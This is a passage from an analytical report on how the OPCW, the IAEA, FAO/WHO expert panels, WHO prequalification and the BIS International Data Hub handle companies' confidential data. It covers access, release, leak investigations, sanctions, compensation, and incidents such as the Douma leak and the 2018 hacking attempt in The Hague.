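Under the annex, the secretariat must routinely give states parties the data they need to be sure the others are complying. These data include initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the treaty requires the secretariat to supply to every state. Under the policy, states parties have an "unconditional" need to know this information. Each government wants to judge for itself whether the others are keeping to the treaty.

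If the plant's government marks its annual declaration Highly Protected, the declaration is sent more securely and its copies are recorded, but it still goes to the same states parties. The policy expressly denies states the power to block circulation that the treaty requires.

According to the 2025 update, the secretariat distributes redacted declarations twice a year in a set that officials call a "batch". The update does not specify what the secretariat removes, so a plant manager cannot tell from it whether foreign officials will see the plant's capacity or last year's tonnage.

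The parameter sheet and the customer list, the documents most useful to a competitor, should reach fewer governments than the declaration, which is less revealing and widely shared. The annex does not list inspection papers like these among the data that the secretariat must routinely share. Another government would need a specific reason to see them, such as having formally asked for clarification of a suspected violation. The director general or the authorized delegate would have to confirm that reason, and the plant's own state would have to agree.

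A state that receives OPCW information must use it only in connection with its rights and duties under the treaty, and must protect it at least as well as comparable national secrets. The level of protection therefore varies by country, since some governments guard commercial files much better than others. On request, a state must explain how it handles the information, and the director general may ask for regular reports. But these are the state's own accounts, and the policy does not provide for OPCW staff to inspect a ministry's safes or servers.

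The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, even if each one is careful. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 governments hold a declaration and each has one chance in a thousand of losing control of it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5 percent. Real governments differ widely, and some own chemical companies that compete with the declared plant. Officials may use the data only for treaty purposes, so they may not pass a rival's production figures to such a company, but outsiders would find it hard to prove that an official had done so.

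### Release to anyone else

The policy uses "release" only for disclosure outside the OPCW and the parts of member governments that deal with the treaty. Outside recipients would include newspapers, universities, other international organizations, the governments of non-member states, and agencies of member states that have nothing to do with the treaty.

The director general may publish general information that does not relate to a particular state, and most factual information about the organization itself. Unclassified information about a state can become public if that state requests or consents to its release. A declassified document still needs separate approval before it is released.

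Confidential information can be shared if the state it refers to consents. In all other cases, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, or the 41-member Executive Council decides. Under the policy, such decisions are expected mainly when one of these bodies takes a serious matter to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council, or asks the International Court of Justice for an opinion.

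The director general prepares the proposal, which must show that the recipient needs the information for a role in carrying out the treaty. Staff should first remove confidential details that are irrelevant to that purpose. The director general must also confirm that the recipient can protect the material. The release may have further conditions. For example, the recipient may have to return or destroy the document after a set period, or the document may be shown on a screen during a meeting without giving participants copies. If the OPCW reported a suspected violation at the thiodiglycol plant to the Security Council, it could probably give the missing tonnage without naming any customers.

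The policy is less clear about whether the governing bodies could release a document over the objection of the state concerned. One paragraph allows the Conference or the Council to decide when the state has not consented. Another requires the director general to obtain the state's written consent while preparing the proposal, but adds that a state may not refuse in order to avoid its obligations under the treaty. The most natural reading is that a state can block an ordinary request but cannot hide a violation by refusing. A company in a country under serious suspicion therefore has less certainty that its information will stay confidential than the basic rule of consent suggests.

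The government's consent can also work against the company, because the policy does not require the government to ask the plant's owner before agreeing to release the customer list to an outside body. Once the government agrees, the policy allows the release without further consultation.

### The IAEA's rules

The IAEA's confidentiality duties appear in several documents from different decades. The oldest is its founding Statute, which forbids the director general and staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their official duties. The ban is subject to their responsibilities to the agency, so an inspector can report a finding to a supervisor.

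Safeguards agreements add duties for the organization as a whole. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document on which comprehensive agreements are based, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not publish what it learns under the agreement or pass it to any state, organization or person, with two main exceptions. It may give specific information to the Board of Governors, its 35-member governing body, and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as much as is necessary to carry out the agreement. It may also publish summaries about nuclear material under safeguards if the Board and the states directly concerned agree.

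Far fewer parties see nuclear accounts than see chemical declarations. South Korea does not routinely receive Japan's accounts for a nuclear fuel plant, but it can receive a declaration about a Japanese chemical plant. This is because IAEA staff evaluate each country's accounts and draw a conclusion that the other members largely accept on trust, whereas governments in the chemical treaty receive some of the raw information so that they can check one another.

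Article 15 of the Additional Protocol, the optional supplement of 1997, requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must cover the handling of information, the conditions of staff employment and the procedure after an alleged breach, and the Board must approve it and review it periodically. The drafters probably borrowed some of this from the chemical treaty's annex, which was completed several years earlier, uses the same phrase and covers these topics in three of its four parts. Article 14 of the Protocol requires transmissions of information, including data sent automatically from surveillance equipment, to take due account of the need to protect commercially sensitive information.

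Outsiders can see less of how the IAEA applies all this. "Safeguards Confidential" is a familiar marking for material from its verification work, and reports to the Board commonly carry the words "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". But the agency does not appear to have published anything as detailed as the OPCW's damage tests and examples. A nuclear company can read that a strict regime exists and that the Board has approved it, but it apparently cannot look up the level that a particular document should receive, as a chemical company can for its customer list.

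Board papers also go to member states without a current seat on the Board. The Board receives an annual report on how safeguards are implemented, but the public normally sees only a statement of conclusions and some background. The annual report focuses on the agency's findings and is unlikely to contain a centrifuge drawing or a plant's list of suppliers.

The Board receives more detail when the agency suspects a problem. The agency's reports on Iran have given numbers of installed centrifuges and quantities of enriched uranium at named plants. Iran has complained repeatedly that such detail exceeds what paragraph 5 allows. The agency can reply that the Board could hardly judge the case without it. The paragraph permits disclosure "to the extent necessary", and more disclosure becomes necessary as suspicion grows, so an operator cannot know in advance exactly which figures the Board will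 see.

### The rights belong to states

The state chooses the classification level for the thiodiglycol plant's information and can later change it. The state also receives the notice about staff and decides whether to consent to the information's release. The plant's owner has none of these rights in the OPCW's system and has no right to ask the secretariat who has opened its file. If the owner worries about the customer list, it has to persuade its national authority to act.

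The authority will often want to help the owner, because a leak would embarrass the government and discourage other firms from cooperating. But the two can disagree, and the OPCW will then follow the government's wishes. For example, a foreign ministry may favour showing the customer list to a suspicious neighbouring country to clear its own country's name, even if the owner would rather let the suspicion remain.

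Any procedural right for the company has to come from national law. In the United States, a nuclear licensee can ask the NRC not to send a document to the IAEA. The NRC treats this separately from a request to withhold proprietary information from the public, and the licensee must refer specifically to the rule on sending documents to the IAEA. If a licensee files only the more familiar request to withhold a document from the public, the NRC may grant it and still send the document to the IAEA.

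A licensee has the right to ask its own government, through the NRC, to keep a document in the country, but the government makes the decision. The NRC also considers the IAEA's own duty to protect commercial secrets. This can work against the licensee, because the better the IAEA's protections look, the weaker the case for keeping the document in the country.

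## Scientific and financial bodies that receive company data directly

The owner of the thiodiglycol plant has to rely on its government to protect its file at the OPCW. Some international bodies deal with companies more directly and review their evidence instead of inspecting for violations, which is closer to the work of a scientific panel. Other scientists want to check the conclusions these bodies publish, a difficulty that inspectorates face less often.

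### Pesticide residues and food additives

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) run two expert groups on chemicals in food. The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) covers pesticides, and the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) covers additives, contaminants and traces of veterinary drugs. Governments use the groups' advice when they negotiate international food standards.

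A company that makes a sweetener has no international duty to send JECFA anything. WHO's *Food Additives*, the call for data before the committee's ninety-second meeting, invites producers, governments, interested organizations and individuals to submit published or unpublished studies. It asks for detailed laboratory reports, including data on individual animals, and warns that summaries alone are not enough. WHO's *Veterinary Drug Residues in Food* sets the same terms for animal medicines. FAO's *Calls for data and experts* also invites those who submit data to write summaries. A company may therefore write the first summary of its own study, but the experts can compare it with the full report.

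In return, WHO promises to safeguard confidential studies and use them only for the evaluation. Its general undertaking for people who receive confidential material requires them to use it only for a stated purpose and share it only with others who need it and have accepted similar duties. The experts on the two food panels presumably sign this undertaking or a similar one.

Producers take part mostly to gain market access. Without an agreed safe level, a country that imports fruit may refuse a shipment with traces of an unfamiliar pesticide, and growers will then hesitate to use that pesticide. The incentive is weaker for contaminants. WHO's *Food Contaminants* promises the same secrecy to anyone with evidence on health effects or on how much of a contaminant occurs in food. But no company needs a contaminant approved for sale, and one that has found lead in its own cereal gains little by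 telling an international committee. Such evidence depends mainly on goodwill or national monitoring.

After the meeting, FAO and WHO publish summaries of the studies in monographs. For an additive, the usual result is an acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. In the simplest case, the experts take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals (the NOAEL) and divide it by 100. This allows a factor of ten for differences between animals and people, and another ten for differences among people:

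ADI = NOAEL / (10 × 10).

Suppose that rats showed no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day but had liver damage at the next higher dose. Dividing 50 by a safety factor of 100 gives an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams for a person who weighs 60 kilograms. A reader of the monograph can check this arithmetic and dispute the factor of 100, but would need the laboratory report to check whether the livers of the rats given 50 milligrams were healthy.

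A competitor could also show the monograph to a national regulator as proof that the chemical is safe, and get its own version approved without paying for animal studies. FAO's *Use of JMPR reports and evaluations by registration authorities* tries to prevent this. It tells regulators not to register a product on the basis of a JMPR evaluation unless the data owner has authorized it, or the regulator has received the data from the owner or from someone with the owner's permission. Volumes of JECFA's evaluations carry the same notice.

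The notice only says what a regulator "should" do, and FAO cannot force a ministry to comply. In countries whose laws already give the owner a period of exclusive use, the notice probably adds little. Elsewhere, the owner depends on the regulator choosing to follow it.

### WHO prequalification of medicines and vaccines

Prequalification is WHO's assessment of whether a health product is good enough for United Nations agencies, such as UNICEF, to buy. It began with vaccines in 1987 and now also covers medicines, diagnostic tests and other products. WHO says that UN agencies, governments and other large buyers purchase billions of dollars' worth of health products each year for people in poorer countries. Manufacturers want a share of this market, so they let WHO examine their files and pay for the assessment. A vaccine maker pays a screening fee, an evaluation fee and an annual fee, plus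 the cost of WHO's site visits.

WHO (2013) requires a vaccine maker to submit a file that includes chapters on staff, premises, production, quality control, stability and clinical experience. The manufacturer is supposed to identify any confidential information in writing when it hands the file over, but WHO promises to treat everything submitted as confidential, so unmarked information should be protected too.

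WHO makes this promise to the company itself. The vaccine procedure treats the contents of the file as "proprietary to the manufacturer", and a model WHO agreement for a related scheme likewise describes the information as the owner's property. WHO's duty does not cover information that WHO or its experts can clearly show they already knew, that was already public or became public through no fault of theirs, or that they obtained lawfully from someone else.

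Outside experts read much of the file, but must first sign a confidentiality agreement. They may not use the information for any other purpose or reveal the team's deliberations and findings without WHO's agreement. They must also confirm that they have no financial or other ties to any party that would profit from the secrets or has a stake in the result. In a separate declaration, they disclose jobs, consulting and research money from the previous four years, current investments worth more than $10,000, and whether the work would give them access to a competitor's confidential information.

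The manufacturer receives the experts' names and CVs before the work begins, and may reject an expert within 15 days if it has a concern that WHO cannot resolve. This right is valuable because the person best able to understand a vaccine process may have spent years working for a rival. However, a manufacturer could also use a complaint about secrecy to remove a strict reviewer. Companies have a weaker right over inspectors under WHO (2021), the procedure for medicines made with living cells, such as insulin. The company may object within 10 days, and WHO then "reserves the right" to cancel that inspector's work.

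The vaccine procedure does not appear to set a penalty for an expert who leaks. WHO could presumably end the expert's contract and never hire them again. The manufacturer could not easily sue, because WHO (2021) expressly preserves the legal immunities of WHO and its experts.

National regulators can see much more than the public. WHO may share a company's application and dossier with interested regulators that have given a suitable confidentiality undertaking. Under a separate scheme that helps countries approve prequalified products faster, the product's holder consents to the sharing on a form provided in WHO (2020). Under the terms in WHO (2016), the regulator must use the information only for the agreed purpose and share it only with people who need it and have accepted equally strict duties. The regulator's contact persons can receive the full assessment and inspection reports and any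 laboratory results. They sign an undertaking, also in WHO (2016), to protect the secret access code for the restricted website.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Update to Confidentiality Commitment* records that, under an arrangement dating from October 2011, WHO's medicines division must protect non-public information it receives from the agency. The agency must do the same for information from WHO.

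WHO publishes an assessment report on each prequalified product and inspection reports on sites that met its standards. It also publishes negative outcomes, such as notices of concern and suspension. WHO owns the reports, and a company cannot stop publication by withdrawing its application. Under the 2021 procedure, WHO removes only commercially sensitive information, defined as trade secrets and similar know-how, such as formulas and processes, and commercial confidences, such as development plans. The definition does not mention trial results or safety problems, so a company would find it hard to keep them out of a report just because they were embarrassing.

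One clause in the 2021 procedure is less reassuring for companies because it allows WHO to publish, or share with governments and UN agencies, "any confidential information" it obtains during the process. The same clause requires WHO to protect commercially sensitive information, so it probably does not allow WHO to publish a formula, but a cautious company lawyer would want clearer wording.

In June 2026 WHO published a draft revision of the vaccine procedure (WHO, 2026). The draft would still let manufacturers object to the proposed experts and require outside inspectors to follow WHO's secrecy rules. It no longer has a separate section on confidentiality, but it would require manufacturers to sign a letter of agreement before the assessment starts. If that letter contains confidentiality terms, as its counterpart under the 2021 procedure does, companies may lose little. Outsiders, however,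 would find it harder to see what WHO has promised.

Buyers can rely on more than the secret file. At least once a year, laboratories under contract to WHO test samples from three to five batches of each vaccine supplied through UN agencies. A laboratory in a country that receives the vaccine can also test it and complain. These tests can reveal a weak batch but provide little evidence of whether the original trial was honest. WHO relies on inspectors to check that by comparing trial data with the records at clinical sites. In 2004 it removed several generic HIV medicines from its list after inspections found problems in the studies that were meant to show they matched the original drugs.

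### Large banks and the International Data Hub

During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, supervisors knew too little about how much the largest banks owed one another. In 2009 the G20 governments called for better collection and sharing of data, which led to the International Data Hub. The hub is hosted by the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks. *International Sharing of Granular Data on Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (Tissot, Piazza and Bese Goksu, 2017), a set of slides for a workshop in Frankfurt, describes the hub's rules.

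The hub receives data less directly than the two health bodies do, because each bank reports to the authority in its home country, which passes the data on. The first phase, in 2013, covered each bank's 50 largest exposures to named counterparties, meaning the institutions whose failure would cost it most. Later phases added each bank's main sources of funding and a balance sheet broken down by currency, maturity, country and other categories.

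Access depends on the type of report. The most sensitive reports name both the bank and its counterparties, and go only to authorities in places that supply data. Home supervisors had access first, followed by the home authorities that watch for risks to the whole financial system. In 2017 participants were still working out access for international institutions with a mandate for financial stability. They had agreed to provide aggregate figures that would not reveal which banks had supplied the data.

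The authorities, rather than the banks, agree to this sharing by signing a multilateral memorandum that limits the data to specific uses. They assess each other's confidentiality rules before joining, and a governance group oversees the pooling and sharing. Tissot and colleagues mention no point at which a bank must consent before another authority sees its report. The counterparties have even less control, since some are not supervised by any participating authority and may not know they are named in the hub.

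Banks supply the data because their supervisors require it, while the authorities take part because they receive other countries' data in return. The US bank regulator Michael Hsu, in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* (2023), said the hub gave national authorities a view of risk across banks that was "unavailable elsewhere". This benefit does not persuade every country to join. In early 2017, China had banks on the list of the most important banks but did not take part.

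Outsiders cannot easily check Hsu's praise, because the evidence is the secret data. This matters less than it would for a food additive, since the hub does not certify to the public that a bank is safe. Secrecy also helps prevent bank runs, which is a good reason for it apart from competition. If the public learned that a bank depended on three nervous lenders, its depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure that the supervisors were trying to prevent.

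### Incentives and sanctions compared

| | FAO/WHO expert meetings | WHO prequalification | International Data Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Producers, governments, other organizations and individuals | Manufacturers | Home authorities, with data from their banks |
| Incentive | Market access; mostly goodwill for contaminants | Sales to UN agencies and other large buyers | Legal duty for banks; access to others' data for authorities |
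| Readers | Panel experts and FAO and WHO staff | WHO staff, outside experts and national regulators under secrecy terms | Participating authorities; international institutions for aggregate data |
| Publication | Monographs that summarize the studies | Assessment and inspection reports; notices of problems | No public verdicts on individual banks |
| Sanction for disclosure | Probably loss of the expert's role; no known fine | Probably loss of the expert's role; no known fine | Probably loss of trust and access; national secrecy law for officials |

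The sanctions look weak next to the value of the secrets. WHO cannot send an expert to prison, and a memorandum between supervisors is normally not a treaty that a court can enforce. The three systems depend heavily on people wanting to be invited back. That probably works well for a toxicologist with a reputation to protect, but it would be less effective against someone who expected to make enough money from the secrets to retire.

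Companies cooperate more because of incentives than because of secrecy rules. A vaccine maker accepts some risk of a leak because it cannot sell to UNICEF otherwise, and a bank has no choice about handing over its data. Neither case shows that secrecy rules alone would persuade a company with nothing to gain from sharing. The closest test is the FAO/WHO panels' work on contaminants, where the panels can offer companies little beyond a promise to handle their data carefully.

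### Secret evidence and public conclusions

The best-known dispute over unpublished studies concerns glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. In March 2015 WHO's cancer agency, which relies on publicly available evidence, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. In May 2016 JMPR, which also had unpublished company studies, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer through food. Critics objected that independent scientists could not examine the studies that might explain the difference. The conclusions differed partly because the cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at any dose, while JMPR assesses the risk from the amounts people are likely to eat.

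Still, the critics have a point about detail, because a conclusion can depend on a single animal. Suppose one of 50 untreated rats develops a tumour, compared with six of 50 treated rats. If the chemical has no effect, a standard one-sided test (Fisher's exact test) gives a 5.6 percent chance of a difference at least this large in that direction. If a pathologist finds a tumour in one more treated rat, the chance falls to 3.0 percent. Many scientists use 5 percent as the cutoff, so only the second result would count as a warning. A published summary of the first might report only that the difference was not significant.

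Defenders reply that this is why the panels ask for data on individual animals, which journal reviewers seldom see. Company studies for regulators also normally follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on record-keeping and quality checks that inspectors can audit. Journal editors have little interest in long studies that find no harm, so a panel that used only published work would miss much of the evidence. These are good reasons to let experts read unpublished studies, but they do not fully answer the critics, because good records cannot correct a poor design and the public still has to trust a small group of readers.

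Outside researchers were able to check claims about the flu drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, once they had the full trial reports. Much of the case that the drug prevented serious complications came from company trials that had never been published in full. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, spent years asking the manufacturer, Roche, for the complete reports and received them in 2013. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Other researchers disputed this, but both sides could now base their arguments on the full trial evidence.

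A company may object less to people reading its study than to a rival using it to win approval. FAO's notice to regulators distinguishes between the two. The European Union has gone further. In 2019 its General Court overturned the food safety authority's refusal to release glyphosate studies. Since 2021 EU law has required the authority to publish the studies companies submit with new applications, except for confidential parts such as details of the manufacturing process. Publication does not give a rival the right to rely on the studies for its own approval.

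This solution suits toxicology, since the results of a rat study do not reveal how to make the chemical. The owner still takes some risk, because a regulator outside Europe might accept a copied study. The solution would not work for a vaccine's production process or a bank's list of lenders, because the damage comes from people reading that information.

Regulators sometimes keep more secret than they need to. At the same Frankfurt workshop, Ruth Judson of the US Federal Reserve Board described a 2013 proposal for banks to publish 24 items about their exposure to individual countries, up from 9. The agencies received few comments, most of them favourable and none strongly negative. Judson concluded that public disclosure can often be easier than regulators expect.

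Statistics Canada told the workshop that it had relaxed a rule from the 1970s, under which it suppressed a total if only one firm had reported the item, even when thousands could have. Now it also considers how many firms could have reported it. If three firms could have bought a radar system and only one did, the published total does not reveal the buyer. In a table of 171 figures on Canadian investment abroad for 2015, the change reduced the number suppressed from 77 to 23. The method works less well in an industry with only a few large firms, where an informed reader can often guess which one a figure describes.

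## Leaks: the record, the investigations and the remedies

If the customer list from the thiodiglycol plant turned up in a rival's sales office, the owner would want the leaker found and punished, and the lost business paid for. The plant, its national authority, the inspectors and a few analysts in The Hague would all have had access to the list. The OPCW has a detailed procedure for finding the leaker and some power to punish its own staff, but it does not compensate the owner for lost business.

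### How the OPCW investigates a suspected leak

The OPCW policy defines a breach of confidentiality as any unauthorized disclosure of the organization's information, whatever the intention or the consequences. An analyst who leaves a company's customer list on a train commits a breach if a stranger reads it. If nobody reads it, the analyst has still violated the duty to protect the list, because breaking the handling rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure counts as a violation.

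The director general must investigate promptly if there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, meaning that specific facts support a reasonable belief that one occurred. The director general must do the same if a state party alleges a violation, however weak the evidence. The state should make the allegation in writing and, as far as it can, describe the information, when and where it leaked, and the likely damage. The plant's owner can also send the director general what it knows, and strong evidence would oblige the director general to investigate, but an owner with only a suspicion needs its government to make the allegation.

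Once the director general decides to proceed, any states and staff members involved should receive written notice immediately. This is fair to an innocent analyst, but it gives a guilty one time to delete messages, because the special restrictions on suspects become available only after a preliminary review.

The review looks for a prima facie case, meaning an allegation with enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to find a violation. A photocopy of the list that still shows the OPCW's copy number would probably qualify, but a well-timed offer from the rival to two of the plant's customers probably would not, since the rival could have learned about them from the customers themselves. If there is no case, the director general can close the investigation or first consult the government that complained. If there is a case and it affects a state's interests, the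 director general notifies the Executive Council, which can ask for details but gets them only if that state consents.

When there is a prima facie case against a serving employee, the director general can remove some of the person's duties, block access to certain information, stop pay or, if the case appears serious, suspend the person. The employee should receive a registered letter giving the reasons and any means of appeal. If the suspect is a government, the director general can only propose measures, and the Executive Council decides.

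Investigators may collect evidence inside the OPCW, interview staff in confidence and ask governments for help. For the customer list, they would probably start with the access log and the register of numbered copies. A government that received the list must, on request, name the officials who got it. Company representatives can take part in consultations if their government nominates them. But under the policy, investigators may not use coercion, and people are expected to cooperate only "to the extent possible". The policy also gives the OPCW no power to search an analyst's home or obtain bank records. If the leaker photographed the list with a private phone, the investigation may only narrow the suspects to six people.

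The director general writes the report in two versions. The full version goes only to those directly involved, including the accused staff and the state that complained. Any state party can ask for a version without the confidential material, and a summary appears in the director general's annual report on confidentiality. The plant's owner is not among the listed readers, so it has to learn the result from its government.

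A report that finds a breach should assess how serious it was, considering whether the person acted deliberately, whether the leak broke a specific agreement, how much damage it did or could have done, and whether anyone gained from it. If there was no breach, the report should explicitly clear the accused.

The investigation has no final deadline, but after three months the director general should send the complaining state a progress report that explains any delay. If the obstacles look insurmountable, the director general may end the investigation and ask that the Confidentiality Commission consider the case.

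The director general is mainly responsible for protecting confidential information and also directs the investigation personally, although a senior staff member can do much of the work. A serious leak therefore reflects badly on the office that has to judge it. There is no separate procedure for an accusation against the director general. A state dissatisfied with the report can take the matter to the Commission, but only after trying to settle it through consultations.

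### Punishing the leaker

The OPCW annex on confidentiality obliges the director general to discipline staff who have violated their duties. The penalty depends on the severity of the breach and the person's share of responsibility, and the employee can appeal. Some of these disputes may reach the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which hears employment cases from many international bodies. According to OPCW (2025), the organization's annual report for 2024, its lawyers represent it before this tribunal. The possibility of outside review probably makes a director general cautious about dismissing someone on circumstantial evidence.

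Former employees face lighter sanctions. The director general can censure them in writing, bar them from future work at the OPCW, or withdraw financial entitlements, such as those from its provident fund. These sanctions would do little to deter an analyst who sold the list after retiring and collecting the money.

Prosecution is a more serious threat, but OPCW staff have immunity from national courts for their official acts and may keep it after they leave. The annex lets the director general waive this immunity "in cases of serious breaches". The policy is narrower, allowing a waiver only if the breach is serious and has caused damage, and investigators have established individual responsibility. Even then, the director general may refuse, and a decision to waive can be appealed.

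These conditions could protect some guilty people. If three analysts copied the list and investigators cannot tell which of them sold it, none of them loses immunity. An analyst whom the OPCW catches before the buyer uses the list may also keep immunity, because there is no damage yet.

After a waiver, some country still has to prosecute. Under the policy, states are to take the legal measures that would make this possible, but each state decides for itself whether its courts have jurisdiction. If an analyst living in the Netherlands sold a Brazilian plant's list to an Indian buyer, all three countries might have an interest in the case, but each might prefer to leave it to the others.

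The policy also covers companies and governments outside the secretariat. If a company appears to have profited from a leak, its government "may be required" to take legal action. Legal action could help the plant more than dismissing the analyst would, because a court might order the rival to stop using the list. If a government leaked the list, it must explain how it handled the document and take appropriate legal action. The director general can also raise the matter with the Executive Council, but the breach procedure sets no penalty for the state.

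### The Confidentiality Commission

The Confidentiality Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Governments nominate them and the Conference of the States Parties appoints them, but they serve in a personal capacity. Under the policy, they should have experience in fields such as dispute settlement, the chemical industry, data security and law.

Members of the Commission may not hold "any other office" in the OPCW or its organs, a rule that may be hard to keep when many of the candidates are working diplomats. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), an Iranian ambassador joined the Commission in October 2025 for a term that runs until April 2027. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists the same ambassador among the Council's vice-chairs and coordinators,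 reporting on chemical weapons issues. Unless he had left the Commission by then, the two roles seem to conflict with the rule.

The Commission can consider a dispute between a state and the OPCW over a breach, a dispute the Conference refers to it, or one that two states agree to bring. A company cannot bring a case. If the plant's government accused the secretariat of leaking the customer list, the Commission would first try to mediate, normally through a committee of five members, one from each region. If mediation failed, it would write a report on the facts with recommendations that would not bind either side.

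The Commission can make a binding decision only if two states in dispute agreed to this when they referred the case. It cannot make one in a dispute between a state and the OPCW, the kind most likely to follow a leak by staff. When members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs 14 votes, two-thirds of the whole Commission.

In 2016 the OPCW stated that the Commission had received no disputes since it was set up in 1997. Later statements are less direct. OPCW (2018) reported another simulated exercise and described the Commission as ready to act "if called upon", a phrase Melono repeated in May 2024. That year the members practised conciliation and arbitration on an invented case, with help for the first time from staff of the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The Court has agreed to act as the Commission's registry in a real dispute.

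The Commission must report to the Conference every year on any disputes. In November 2025 the Conference noted the Commission's latest report, welcomed three new members and recorded nothing else about the Commission's work. Very likely, then, no dispute had reached the Commission by that date, although the OPCW did not say so as plainly as it had in 2016.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that there have been no leaks. A government can complain privately to the director general, and it may see little point in a procedure that produces only advice. Even the bitter dispute over the OPCW's work in Syria does not appear to have reached the Commission.

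### Who pays the company

Under the confidentiality annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" that members of its secretariat commit. This clause is separate from the organization's immunity from suit, so the OPCW could still use it as a defence if it waived immunity for the plant's claim. The clause makes no exception for gross negligence or for leaks by senior staff.

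Governments had a practical reason to want the clause, even though it leaves the company to bear the whole loss from a leak. Their contributions fund the OPCW, whose regular budget is about €80 million a year, and a single valuable process could be worth more than that.

The owner can still try to recover its loss from the rival, the leaker or its own government. The rival is usually the best target, because it has the list and can presumably pay. Many countries let the owner of a trade secret sue a business that acquired it knowing it was stolen. But the owner needs proof, and much of it may be in the OPCW's files. The leaker probably could not pay much, even if the director general waived the leaker's immunity.

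The OPCW policy expressly does not prescribe compensation by states. States may make their own rules or settle the matter in separate agreements with the organization.

Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, a company can sue the US government in the Court of Federal Claims if an OPCW inspector or official takes or discloses its proprietary information without authorization. The Act treats the loss as a taking of property for a public purpose, for which the US Constitution requires just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court had already accepted that a trade secret can be property in this sense. It would have been harder for a company to show that a leak by a foreign inspector was an act of the US government, but the Act declares that such a leak counts as one.

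The company must notify the US national authority a year before it files the claim, and the authority uses that year to seek redress by diplomatic and other means. In court, the company must first make a prima facie case that its information got out through the acts or omissions of OPCW staff. The government must then disprove the claim. The court considers, among other things, how valuable the information was, how easily others could already obtain it, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

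The test of timing helps a company that never finds the leaker. If a foreign competitor adopts a plant's unusual process 18 months after an inspection, the court can count the timing in the company's favour. The government might reply that the competitor's chemists developed the process themselves, but it would have to produce evidence.

The Act also declares a policy of recovering the money from those responsible. It provides for sanctions on foreign companies and governments that knowingly encouraged an OPCW employee to disclose American business secrets, and for refusing visas to employees who wilfully disclosed them. The prison term of up to five years for American officials who leak also applies to OPCW staff, although a prosecutor would first need a waiver of immunity.

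No published judgment appears to have awarded compensation under these provisions, so their practical value is uncertain. They also cover only leaks by the OPCW and the US government. If an official in a third country leaked a declaration that the OPCW had properly circulated, the company would have to seek compensation another way. Still, the Act moves much of the risk from the company to the taxpayer. A company operating in a country without such a law would have to rely on general rules of state liability, and it might struggle to show that the government did anything wrong by obeying a treaty.

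### Leaks and break-ins at the OPCW

The best-documented leak from the OPCW concerned a wartime attack in the Syrian town of Douma, where dozens of people died in April 2018. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon there. Two months later an internal engineering assessment appeared online, questioning whether two gas cylinders found at the scene had fallen from an aircraft. WikiLeaks published more internal e-mails and drafts late that year.

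In February 2020 the OPCW released the results of an inquiry by independent investigators, who concluded that two former inspectors had violated their duty to protect confidential information. Fernando Arias, then the director general, said the two were not whistle-blowers and had known only part of the evidence. The inspectors and their supporters said managers had suppressed legitimate scientific doubts. The dispute over the cylinders does not change the finding on confidentiality, because the policy has no exception for leaks that serve the public interest.

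The findings came out about nine months after the assessment appeared. Both men had left the OPCW by then, so it could use only the lighter sanctions for former staff, and it does not appear to have announced any waiver of immunity. Such penalties do little to deter people who leak out of conviction. An inspector who believes that the organization is misleading the world may accept the loss of a pension. An inspector is unlikely to make that kind of sacrifice to leak a chemical plant's customer list, so the case is a better guide to leaks of political secrets than of commercial ones.

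In the same month as the attack on Douma, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers in The Hague. They had parked a rented car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The boot held an antenna and other equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The Netherlands expelled the men, who carried diplomatic passports, and made the operation public in October 2018. Russia denied attempting a cyberattack.

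The Dutch government said it had stopped the operation in time, and no evidence has emerged that the officers obtained any files. The most likely targets were the OPCW's work on Douma and on the nerve agent used in Salisbury the month before. But an intruder looking for files on Salisbury might also find industrial files, unless the organization keeps them on a separate system, as the OPCW's rules on classified networks are meant to ensure. According to the Dutch authorities, the men also planned to go on to Switzerland, where the Spiez laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. A plant's secrets could be stolen from a laboratory even if they were hidden from the secretariat's staff.

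After the break-in at its headquarters on 3 December 2021, the OPCW rebuilt the entrance lobby with new turnstiles, doors and floor-to-ceiling glass panels. At the end of 2024 it still needed about €6 million of work to comply fully with the United Nations' minimum standards for physical security. Half of this was for a new perimeter fence and a system to detect intruders, for which it had secured only €1 million.

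Attackers also sent OPCW staff large numbers of deceptive e-mails and malicious programs in 2024, many of them sophisticated and aimed at particular people. The OPCW monitored and investigated the attacks, but did not say how many there were or identify any that succeeded. It introduced a tool that controls the accounts of users with special access rights, such as system administrators. These accounts are valuable to attackers because they often give access to more files than any analyst is allowed to open.

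Governments also mishandle confidential information. The OPCW counted ten such incidents in 2024, down from 25 the year before, after its security staff had trained national authorities. It gave no details, so some may have been as minor as a missing stamp, while others could have exposed a company's declaration. Ten is a small number for 193 states, but the count includes only errors that someone noticed.

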